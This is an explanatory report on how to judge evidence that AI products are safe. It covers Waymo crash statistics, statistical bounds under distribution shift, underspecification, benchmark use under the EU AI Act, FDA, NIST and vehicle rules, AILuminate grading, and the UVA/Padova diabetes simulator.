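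The total is very close to 275 million miles, but that distance would show that Waymo's cars are no deadlier than human drivers only if nobody died over the course of it. Waymo's comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries, and Clubic notes that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. In the combined category, Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%, which works out at about 3 crashes instead of 58. This is strong evidence about serious crashes as a group, but it doesn't settle whether the cars are deadlier than human drivers.

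The evidence is much better for injuries of any severity. Waymo's 271 million miles exceed the 161 million in the table, and its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The size of that reduction depends heavily on the human rate used. It would be only 13% against RAND's national rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles (0.77 per million), though that comparison would be unfair. RAND counted injured people on all American roads, whereas Waymo counts vehicles in injury crashes on city streets, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and adjusts the human figure for unreported crashes. Any such comparison requires choices like these, and Waymo made them when evaluating its own product.

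An independent study supports the main finding. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body for American car insurers, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report minor scrapes that most drivers never mention, so the researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, and 81% below for crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The analysis used 64 driverless crashes. The researchers couldn't calculate rates for other companies, because those companies don't publish their mileage.

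Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Waymo's result may therefore mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This objection matters less to a regulator approving the whole car than to someone comparing driving software, because the brakes and sensors are part of the product. It matters more to a city that could get some of the same benefit from newer human-driven cars.

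These miles also come from cars already in service, so they could not have supported the original decision to let the cars drive without a human. Waymo assesses each new software release separately before using it, and miles driven by older releases are evidence about the newest one only to the extent that the releases behave alike.

### Using what people already know

Bayesian statisticians would say that the demand for 275 million miles ignores everything an engineer knows about a car before testing it. The 3/n rule uses only the test runs. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, the probability assigned to each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results.

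In a simple case, a product either is sound and never fails, or has a flaw that causes harm in 1% of runs. A regulator wants to be 99% sure that it is sound. If she starts out 50% sure, she needs 458 clean runs. If a good design review and earlier tests have already made her 90% sure, she needs only 239. Each clean run is equally strong evidence in both cases, but she needs fewer in the second because she starts with less doubt.

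*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a general statistics paper, argues that prior information is especially valuable when an event has not yet occurred in the data. One reason is that priors designed to express no information give different estimates. After 1,000 runs without a failure, a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely gives an expected rate of about 1 in 1,000, while another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 1 in 2,000. The paper also advises that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and warns that cautious 95% bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations or decisions.

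A prior is often easiest to judge as a number of test runs. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. If earlier evidence is worth 2,000 of those runs, only 1,000 more are needed. A benchmark result could be part of that earlier evidence, but its weight is hard to set. If each clean benchmark run counts as 1% of a product run, 100,000 of them replace 1,000 runs of the product. MBPO's failure on the Control Suite is a reason to choose a low weight unless someone has shown that results on the benchmark being used predict results for this kind of product.

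The manufacturer also gains from an optimistic prior. A regulator can repeat the calculation with a sceptical prior. If the conclusion changes, most of the assurance came from the manufacturer's prior, and the manufacturer should have to show what that prior is based on.

### When the conditions change

Everything so far assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of later use. If they aren't, the size of the difference limits how much the risk can rise. Let $h(x)$ be the harm in situation $x$, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). Let $P(x)$ be the probability of that situation in the test and $Q(x)$ its probability in use. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

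$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A|P(A)-Q(A)|=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

where $A$ can be any group of situations. The distance is therefore the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to the same group. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no situation in common. The average harm in use then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h]\le\mathbb{E}_P[h]+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

Suppose a delivery robot makes 900 test trips on dry pavements and 100 on wet ones, and harms nobody. Its customers live in a rainier place, where 40% of trips are wet instead of 10%, so the distance between test and use is 0.3. In the worst case, every added wet trip ends in harm. The bound on the risk in use is then 0.003 from the harmless test trips plus 0.3 from the shift, or about 30%, which is useless as evidence of safety.

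With the same 1,000 trips, the manufacturer can lower the bound from 30% to 1.2% if the test report shows that 100 of the clean trips were wet. Those 100 trips limit the failure rate in the rain to about 3%, provided that rain affects the robot in the same way in both places. In the worst case that fits the record, all the risk lies in the rain, and 3% of 40% is 1.2%.

Test runs can't limit the estimated risk in conditions that never occurred in the test. If 5% of customers' trips are in snow and no test trip was, harm could still occur in snow on up to 5% of all trips, however many trips the robot makes without harm on dry pavements. Waymo acknowledges that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its 271 million miles provide no direct evidence about driving in snow.

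Engineers can rarely calculate the distance, because they don't know the probability of every situation. It can also be large for trivial reasons. If two cameras tint their pictures slightly differently, their pictures might never match exactly. The distance is then 1, and the bound allows any amount of harm, even if the tint makes no difference to the product.

### Small differences at every step

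A policy that acts repeatedly can gradually drift away from its test conditions. An insulin-dosing policy that acts every five minutes, like those in the diabetes study, makes 288 decisions a day. Suppose the simulator is so accurate that, given the same history and action, its probabilities for what happens next are within 0.001 of the patient's true probabilities in total variation distance.

Imagine the simulated day and the real day running side by side from the same starting point. At each step they have at most a 0.001 chance of separating, and once they have separated, anything may happen. Over a day, the chance that they separate is at most

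$$288\times0.001=0.288$$

If each test run is one simulated day, 1,000 runs without harm give an upper bound of 0.003 on the risk of harm per day in the simulator. The allowance for the simulator's errors is 0.288, about a hundred times larger. (The exact limit is about 0.25, because the simulated and real days can diverge for the first time only once.) More simulated runs would reduce the 0.003 but not the 0.288.

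This is a worst case, not a forecast, because it assumes that every separation leads to the worst possible harm. In reality, the patient's glucose might end up two points higher than in the simulation, and the policy would see the new reading and adjust the next dose. The guarantee that Janner and colleagues derived for MBPO has a similar structure and was also too pessimistic to be useful. The calculation still shows that a simulator's accuracy at each step is not enough to establish safety over a whole day. The manufacturer has to compare whole days in the simulator with whole days of real use.

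### What the no-free-lunch theorem says

If mathematics allows such large gaps between test and use, it may seem that it also predicts them. People often cite the no-free-lunch theorem for this. David Wolpert and William Macready proved it in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) for algorithms that search a finite set of candidate solutions for a good one. In its basic form it states that, for any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

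$$\sum_f P(d_m^y\mid f,m,a_1)=\sum_f P(d_m^y\mid f,m,a_2)$$

Here $f$ is a function that gives each candidate one of a finite number of values, and the sum runs over every such function. The algorithm tries $m$ different candidates, and $d_m^y$ is the sequence of values it finds. If every function has equal weight, all algorithms therefore have the same average probability of finding any given sequence of values.

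Eight functions assign a value of 0 or 1 to each of three candidates. Whatever order an algorithm checks the candidates in, it finds its first 1 on the first try for four of the functions, on the second for two, on the third for one, and never for the function that is 0 everywhere.

The theorem does not by itself predict MBPO's failures. It gives equal weight to all functions, the vast majority of which have no pattern, so trying one candidate reveals nothing about the others. Walking robots, by contrast, all obey the same physics, and similar movements usually have similar results. One algorithm could therefore beat another on every robot anyone will ever build and lose only on patternless functions that never come up in practice. The theorem would still hold if MBPO had beaten SAC on all 21 tasks in the main study. It also concerns search among fixed candidates, which is a simpler problem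 than learning to control a robot from experience. A regulator can cite it against a claim that some algorithm is best for every conceivable problem, but not as evidence that a particular product will fail.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Underspecification explains more of the failures in practice. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. If those models behave differently elsewhere, the test results don't distinguish the good ones from the bad ones, and the manufacturer gets one or the other by chance.

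One of their simplest cases is a standard model of an epidemic. In the early days, infections grow at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early data reveal only this difference. With $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$, infections grow by 0.2 a day. With $\beta=0.7$ and $D=2$, they also grow by 0.2 a day, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But in the first, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second, less than 5%. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

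Large neural networks have the same weakness. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image-recognition model, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies scored 75.9% on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so they looked interchangeable. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones.

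All the copies did worse, by an average of 56 points, and the spread between them was much smaller than that. Under some other changes, such as brighter images, the copies differed by only a few tenths of a point. Underspecification adds to the loss from distribution shift and makes it less predictable, but most of the loss in this experiment would have happened with any seed.

The distinction affects the remedy. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks did predict cancer in the training data, so any model trained to do well on those data would tend to use them, and the remedy is better data. When models differ only because of the random seed, some may already behave well, and the manufacturer needs a further test to identify them.

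They found a medical example in models that detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten copies, which again differed only in their random starting values, performed similarly on the cameras used in training. Their accuracy varied more on a type of camera not used in training. Two copies whose stated probabilities had been about equally reliable on the familiar cameras differed markedly on the new one. Only 287 images came from the unfamiliar camera, but the researchers calculated that the small sample was unlikely to explain the extra variation. A clinic with an unfamiliar camera would therefore need test results from that type of camera for the exact copy it will use. If the manufacturer later retrains the model and gets the same score on the old cameras, the clinic still doesn't know how the new copy will perform on the clinic's camera.

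## What current laws, guidance and standards accept as evidence

Regulators mostly want test results for the conditions in which people will use the product. The EU's AI Act, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical devices and the international rules for automated cars all call for tests, but none of them treats a high score on a public benchmark as enough to put a product on the market. A score can still help a company's case, and the table shows how much.

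| Rules or scheme | Role of a benchmark score |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Supporting, if the test suits the system's intended purpose |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | Supporting, and can excuse a model from outside evaluation |
| FDA guidance, AI-enabled devices | Background at most, since each device needs its own test data |
| NIST guidance (voluntary) | Supporting, with advice on how to run and report the test |
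| UN and EU rules, automated vehicles | None for public benchmarks; the maker's own simulation can support approval |
| AILuminate (industry scheme) | Decides the grade, which has no legal force |

### Testing under the AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest product duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams. Article 9 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to test it before sale. The provider has to set metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance that suit the system's intended purpose. A maker of recruitment software might decide that its system may wrongly reject at most 5% of qualified applicants, and that this rate may differ by at most 2 percentage points between men and women. If the company chose the thresholds after seeing the results, it could pick ones the system had already met.

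A public benchmark could supply both the metric and the test data. But Article 10 also requires test data to represent the people the system will be used on and to reflect the place and setting of use. A benchmark built from American job applications would be poor evidence for software that Portuguese hotels will use. The Act therefore requires evidence for step 3, from a good test result to a good result in use. It also covers step 4, because the provider has to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, although the Act sets no figure for this.

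Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, again without setting a number. The legislators did expect benchmarks to play a part, because the article instructs the Commission to work with specialist measurement bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. For now, a score is most visible in the instructions for use, where the provider must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

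In many cases no authority looks at this evidence before the product goes on sale. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, education and credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself and keeps the documents ready for inspection. An outside body is involved for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices that already needed one. A weak benchmark argument for recruitment software may therefore go unchallenged until somebody complains.

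Two other articles deal with evidence from real use. Article 60 lets providers of certain high-risk systems test them on real people before sale, under a plan that the authority has approved. Participants normally have to give informed consent, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The trial can last six months, with one extension. It provides direct evidence for step 3, but it is optional and often small. If no serious errors are found in a trial with 2,000 applicants, the upper bound on the rate of such errors is about 0.15%, assuming that someone would have noticed them. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale, for as long as it is in use.

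These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed them. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for safety components of products that other EU laws already regulate. Systems already in service by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Recruitment software that goes on sale in November 2027 and is not significantly redesigned could therefore avoid the testing duties altogether, unless a public authority uses it, because the Act treats public authorities' systems separately.

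### Why a standard could make a fixed test almost sufficient

A fixed test could become nearly sufficient under EU law in one way, through a harmonised standard. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, a system that meets such a standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements to the extent that the standard covers them. The standard has to come from a European standards body at the Commission's request, and the EU has to publish a reference to it in its Official Journal. If the standard named a benchmark and a pass mark for accuracy, a provider whose system reached the mark could rely on the presumption, and an authority that doubted the system would have to show why.

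No such standard exists, although the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a set of them in May 2023. They missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). The recitals of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) give the delay as one of the reasons for amending the Act.

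Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that on 14 October 2026 the quality management standard EN 18286 became the first standard to gain a presumption of conformity. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) specifies that the presumption extends to Article 17, which deals with how a provider organises its work. The standard offers no presumption on accuracy, because a company can have well-kept records and clear responsibilities and still sell an inaccurate system.

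The standards for accuracy and robustness have been delayed. In December 2025, a single draft, prEN 18229-2, covered both and was due to go out for public comment on 11 February 2026. By July 2026, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, listed that number as a standard on transparency and did not list accuracy or robustness as parts of the series. The German standards body DIN now lists accuracy as part 4 of the series and robustness as part 5, and gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both projects.

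Public comment on the quality management standard ended on 22 January 2026, and the standard appeared in the Official Journal almost nine months later. At the same pace, public comment on the accuracy draft would have to end by about mid-March 2027 for it to have legal effect when the first high-risk duties start.

To save time, the standards bodies can skip the final vote on a draft if the response to the public consultation is positive, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They then deal with the comments in the next version. A known weakness in a test method could therefore remain in the first version, although the Commission still has to check each standard before it gains the presumption of conformity. ETUC reports, for example, that the Commission sent back a draft on cybersecurity with a list of necessary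 improvements, and that its drafters had to rewrite it thoroughly.

Even the finished accuracy standard is unlikely to specify a benchmark. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) doubts that a standard can prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It expects the standard to set out how providers should choose metrics, thresholds and benchmarks, and what evidence they need to show that their choice is appropriate. For robustness, it expects criteria for choosing protective measures and setting the conditions for measuring them. The accuracy project follows this general approach, since its scope in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* is not specific to any sector.

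If the drafters follow this advice, a provider will be able to use a benchmark but will have to justify using it. The effect will depend largely on how strict the criteria are. Almost any benchmark would be acceptable if the provider only had to "consider the relevance" of its choice. A stricter rule could require the provider to compare benchmark results with results on data from the intended users. The provider would then have to produce bridging evidence, meaning evidence that the benchmark result also holds for the product under its operating conditions.

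### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chat services. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm across the EU. A model is in this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this for any model whose training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also put a model below that threshold in the group, using criteria in Annex XIII that include its results on benchmarks and other capability tests, its training data, its number of users and the tools it can use.

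Here a high score can bring the company more duties. That removes the usual incentive to train a model on the test, but it gives the company a reason to test the model half-heartedly. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research centre, also distinguishes capability from risk. A model with middling scores on general tests may still be good at helping someone attack a computer network. The study proposes counting safety benchmarks as well as capability benchmarks, so that either could trigger closer scrutiny.

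Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a code of practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code gives no presumption of conformity, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission has not yet requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

The code lists benchmarks among several acceptable methods, along with attempts by experts to break the model's safeguards and studies of how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. The result of every evaluation must be valid in the test setting, be a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test, and be reproducible by others. The evaluators must also draw out the model's full ability, using tools and software like those a capable wrongdoer would have. Under that rule, a company could not rely on GPT-6 Astra's score with the Standard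 harness to show what the model can do.

Benchmarks have a larger role when a company wants to show that a new model is as safe as an earlier one. The earlier model, called the safe reference model, is usually one whose risks the company has already assessed and found acceptable, and the company must know its design and safeguards well. The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

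- The company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on the relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- The company knows of no other difference between the models that would increase the risk.

The benefit is considerable, since a company with such a model does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk. For benchmark $i$, the second condition amounts to

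$$s_i(\text{new})\le s_i(\text{reference})+\varepsilon$$

where $s_i$ is the score and $\varepsilon$ is the margin. The scores measure dangerous capabilities, so low ones are good news.

A small or noisy benchmark makes this condition easier to meet. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and the reference model gets 40% right. The standard error of each score is about 3.5 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 4.9 points if they are treated as independent. A company that dismissed any difference within the usual 95% range would overlook a rise of up to 9.6 points. The code's word "negligible" should rule that out, but someone has to enforce it. A better rule would require the company to show that any increase is smaller than some limit, say 2 points. It could rarely show this with 200 questions, so it would need a larger benchmark.

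The comparison can also miss risks that the chosen benchmarks don't test. Prandi and colleagues found no questions about evading human oversight in six well-known benchmarks, so those benchmarks couldn't reveal a difference between two models in this respect. The first and third conditions are meant to catch such gaps, but they depend on what the company foresees and knows. If each new model is slightly riskier than its reference, the increases could also add up to a large one over many models, which is a good reason to compare against the original reference from time to time.

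### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA often makes a similar comparison. Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market because their makers have shown that they are as safe and effective as a device already on sale. But for AI devices, the agency wants the comparison to be based on data about the device itself.

The FDA's basic position dates from October 2021, when it and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. Test data must be independent of the training data and come from patients who represent the intended patients. Testing must take place under clinically relevant conditions, and where a doctor works with the software, it should measure how the two perform together. A more detailed draft guidance from January 2025 recommends test data from clinical sites that did not supply the training data, separate results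 for groups such as men and women or older and younger patients, and a confidence interval for each result.

A public set of labelled scans could meet the independence requirement if nobody used it in training. It would seldom meet the other requirements, because the scans come from whatever patients and scanners the original researchers had. Accuracy can fall a long way even when very little changes, as it did on Recht and colleagues' second ImageNet. The benchmark also tests the software without the doctor who would use it.

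FDA regulations set fixed pass marks for some devices, including glucose monitors that send their readings to insulin pumps. For readings below 70 mg/dL, for instance, the maker must show with 95% confidence that more than 85% are within 15 mg/dL of a laboratory measurement. Every company must meet the same threshold, but each has to run its own study on people who resemble its customers. The results are therefore largely comparable across companies, as they would be on a benchmark, even though there is no shared test set.

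Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed a maker to submit a change control plan with its application to the FDA. The plan describes which changes the maker intends to make to the model, how it will retrain and test each new version, and what might go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker doesn't need a new application to release versions that pass the planned tests.

A good plan would require the maker of the eye-disease model that D'Amour and colleagues studied to test every retrained version on photographs from each type of camera in use, and to withhold any version that fell below the agreed accuracy for any camera type. The maker would also need to replace the test photographs occasionally, because repeatedly retraining and testing the model using the same photographs would amount to choosing the best of many models on one test.

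### NIST's advice on benchmarks

NIST does not approve products, and its AI guidance is voluntary, but companies and other agencies use it. A benchmark score alone does not meet two recommendations in its 2023 risk management framework: to measure performance under conditions similar to those of deployment, and to document how far the results generalise beyond those conditions.

In January 2026 NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. It covers choosing a benchmark for a stated purpose, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The purpose comes first because a benchmark that suits one decision may be useless for another. The guide is about measuring soundly, so it mainly helps a regulator with step 1, whether the score is correct.

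A NIST report on statistics, published a month later, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of questions the benchmark might have been drawn from. If a model always gives the same answers and gets 160 of 200 questions right, its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 80%, but its accuracy on the wider population is 80% give or take about 5.5 points. A regulator nearly always needs the second figure, because customers will ask other questions. That figure assumes the benchmark is a random sample of the questions the regulator cares about.

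### Automated cars and credible simulation

The rules for automated cars are the most developed example of how a regulator can combine different kinds of evidence. They are mostly separate from the AI Act, which leaves AI requirements for motor vehicles to the EU's vehicle laws.

A 2022 EU regulation on approving fully automated vehicles requires the manufacturer to describe where and when the vehicle can drive itself. The approval authority audits the vehicle's safety design and the company's safety management. The vehicle is then tested on a track and on public roads, and simulation can cover situations too rare or dangerous to stage. The manufacturer must also report on safety once the vehicles are in service. UN guidelines recommend much the same combination. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on the draft of a broader regulation for automated driving. The draft requires a safety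 case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the vehicle is safe enough for its stated use.

No single test would be enough to show that a car meets the EU regulation's indicative level of acceptable risk, which is $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, or one in 10 million hours. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night would take about 34 years to drive that many hours. A week-long track test can show that the car brakes for a pedestrian, but not that its death rate is this low.

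Simulation can supply the missing hours only if its results hold for the real car, so the regulation requires the manufacturer to prove that its simulation is credible. The manufacturer must document what it will use the simulation for, how good the input data are, how uncertain the results are, and what skills the people running it have. It must also compare simulated results with physical tests of the same situations, and the authority can call for further physical tests. The manufacturer is in the same position as the engineer in the first section, who had a simulator of one particular robot, except that an authority checks its work. ASME V&V 40, a standard for simulation in medical devices, takes a similar approach.

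A public driving benchmark would have no formal place in this process. A manufacturer might use one to choose an object detection method, but the authority would still examine the car. The process also has limits, because a simulation that matches the real car in staged tests may be wrong in other situations, and staged tests necessarily cover the safer and more common ones. The authority must also use its own judgement to weigh an audit against a road test, because the regulation has no formula for combining them.

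### AILuminate, a benchmark that awards grades

For chat products, a fixed benchmark comes closer to being the whole assessment. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released the first full version of its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. It sends a chat system prompts designed to bring out dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answers in 12 hazard categories, and other models judge the answers. The first version had about 24,000 prompts. MLCommons published half of them for practice and kept the other half secret for the official test so that companies could not train on them.

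The result is one of five grades. A system is "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its answers break the rules, which on 12,000 prompts means fewer than 12 answers. The other grades depend on a comparison with a reference system built from freely available models:

| Grade | Rate of rule-breaking answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
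| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

A relative grade can change when the product hasn't. Suppose a system breaks the rules in 0.9% of its answers. If the reference rate is 2%, the system gets a grade of Very Good. If MLCommons later adopts a safer reference with a rate of 1%, the same system gets only Good. That is sensible for buyers who want to know which products are ahead, but if a regulator had written "Very Good" into a rule, the legal requirement would become stricter without the regulator deciding to change it.

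Keeping the prompts secret prevents the worst of the contamination, and the published grading rule makes the result easy to interpret. But MLCommons chooses prompts to cover the hazards rather than sampling them from what customers type, so a regulator who wants a rate of harmful answers in use would still need a calculation like the one by Yu and colleagues. The first version also tested only single exchanges, whereas a person who wants a harmful answer may spend an hour working towards it. Any certificate or insurance policy based on the grade would have the same limits, so its issuer would need separate evidence about real conversations.

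### The case for a fixed public test

Predictability may be the strongest argument for a fixed test, and the EU's experience supports it. For three years, companies knew they would need an "appropriate" level of accuracy but didn't know what "appropriate" would mean. EU legislators concluded that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. With a named test and a pass mark, an engineer could have started work in 2024. The JRC brief accepts part of this argument, as it calls for clear, explicit requirements and warns that a large number of abstract ones would be counterproductive. But it argues that the AI Act covers too many kinds of system for one set of thresholds. No single accuracy test would suit both a system that marks exams and one that controls a power grid.

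That reply is a stronger argument against a universal benchmark than against narrow ones. CEN and CENELEC are preparing a standard for evaluating computer vision, and the international bodies ISO and IEC are preparing one for language processing. Both standards describe how to evaluate a system but do not supply a set of questions. The FDA's rule for glucose monitors shows that a regulator can set the pass mark and let each company collect its own data, at least for a narrow type of product with a measurable right answer.

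Cost is the other main argument, especially for small firms. The Commission's request to the standards bodies, quoted in the JRC brief, lists a level playing field for small and medium-sized companies as one purpose of standards. A start-up can run a public benchmark in an afternoon, but a clinical study at several hospitals might use up its funding. Vanschoren, who worries about burdens on smaller developers, suggests a compromise of running cheap tests first and expensive ones only on models that reach a certain level of capability or are meant for high-risk uses.

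Whether this two-stage scheme is safe depends on how many dangerous models the first-stage test misses. If 5 models in 100 are dangerous and the test detects 80% of those, one dangerous model passes without further examination. Vanschoren himself warns that fixed benchmarks can miss unforeseen harms and that skilled adversaries can get round them. He also wants expert attacks on the model and monitoring after release. A regulator who adopts the scheme should therefore also examine a random sample of the models that pass the first stage, because otherwise nobody will find out what the test misses.

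Supporters of fixed tests also value them because they help authorities compare products and defend decisions. An authority that refuses one product and accepts another can cite their scores on the same test, which is easier to explain to a court than a difference between two safety cases. MLCommons built AILuminate largely to make such comparisons possible. But scores become easier to dispute once someone examines the test closely. After OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, any company that narrowly failed it could have pointed to dozens of tasks with faulty marking.

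A fixed test also lets whoever writes it decide how much harm is acceptable. When a committee sets the pass mark, it may face less public scrutiny than a legislature or an authority would. About 200 people, including representatives of ETUC, ANEC (a consumer organisation) and other civil society groups, took part in the November 2025 meeting of the committee that writes the EU's AI standards, but ETUC notes that the drafts in progress are confidential. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the watchdog for EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

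Companies will train on benchmark questions that are public, but outsiders can't check the marking if the questions are secret. Better procedure can't fully resolve this conflict. A regulator could have an independent laboratory hold the questions, let a few outside auditors inspect them, and publish each set after retiring it. That would cost more than a public benchmark and reduce the advantage for small firms.

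These arguments support using a fixed test as a minimum requirement more than as proof of safety. If a chat service gives instructions for poisoning someone during a reliably scored test, the regulator has good reason to keep it off the market, whatever its maker says about other conditions. A pass is much weaker evidence of safety, because the same service may fail when the request is worded differently, made in another language or made after a longer conversation.

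## Standard tests compared with later results in use

Products that do well in a good standard test should also do well with customers, and a few tests have enough later results to check this. One well-documented case is the type 1 diabetes simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova, which belongs to the same family as the one used to test the insulin-dosing policies. In January 2008 the FDA accepted it as a replacement for animal trials of insulin controllers. The simulator saved developers years of work, but it predicted far fewer episodes of low blood sugar than patients later had.

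### A simulator instead of dogs

An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump, and a control algorithm that reads the sensor and sets the dose. In the mid-2000s regulators wanted to see such a system work safely in animals before anyone tried it on people. *In silico assessment of biomedical products* (Viceconti, Cobelli and colleagues, 2017) mentions one that was tested in eight dogs and then in ten people. Animal studies were slow, and tests in eight dogs reveal little about how much human patients differ from each other.

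*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulator that replaces everything except the insulin-dosing algorithm. In the simulated body, a meal passes through the stomach and gut, and its glucose enters the blood. The liver adds glucose, the brain uses it at a constant rate, and muscle and fat take up more when there is more insulin. The kidneys excrete some when blood glucose rises above a certain level. This model has 13 differential equations and 35 parameters. A second model adds the errors of a real sensor, whose readings lag behind blood glucose and tend to stay too high or too low for a while. A third models the delay before insulin delivered under the skin reaches the blood. The algorithm receives only the simulated sensor readings and calculates a dose, as it would with a patient.

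The developers checked the sensor model against 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients. About 69% of the real readings were within 10 mg/dL of the true value, compared with 67% of the simulated ones.

A virtual patient is one set of values for the parameters. The simulator has 300 virtual patients, made up of 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Insulin's effect on glucose uptake is about seven times as strong in the most responsive virtual adult as in the least responsive one.

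Engineers can also run tests that would be too dangerous to run on a person. In one, the insulin pump jams at its maximum rate and empties its 300-unit reservoir into a virtual patient. If the patient is very sensitive to insulin, their glucose falls from a steady 110 mg/dL to 70 in 37.5 minutes, while a resistant patient's takes more than two hours. An alarm that allowed somebody an hour to react would therefore come too late for the first patient.

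### Where the virtual patients came from

The simulator's data came from 204 people without diabetes who, according to Viceconti and colleagues, were part of a study of "youth pills" for elderly men and women. The researchers gave them a meal and used three chemically labelled forms of glucose to measure separately how fast glucose entered the blood from food, how fast the liver produced it and how fast the body used it. Ordinary blood tests show only the net result of these flows, which is not enough to fit a model this detailed.

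In 2006 nobody had comparable measurements for people with type 1 diabetes. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, describe how the developers got round this. In outline, they drew each virtual adult's parameters $\theta$ from a distribution with

$$\text{mean}(\theta)=\mu_{\text{healthy}}+\Delta,\qquad \text{cov}(\theta)=\Sigma_{\text{healthy}}$$

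The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each parameter varies from person to person and which parameters vary together. The developers left it unchanged but shifted some of the averages by an amount $\Delta$ to reflect what doctors knew about the disease, such as the liver's higher glucose output. They then shifted averages again to create adolescents and children from the diabetic adults, with higher insulin sensitivity in children and lower sensitivity in adolescents.

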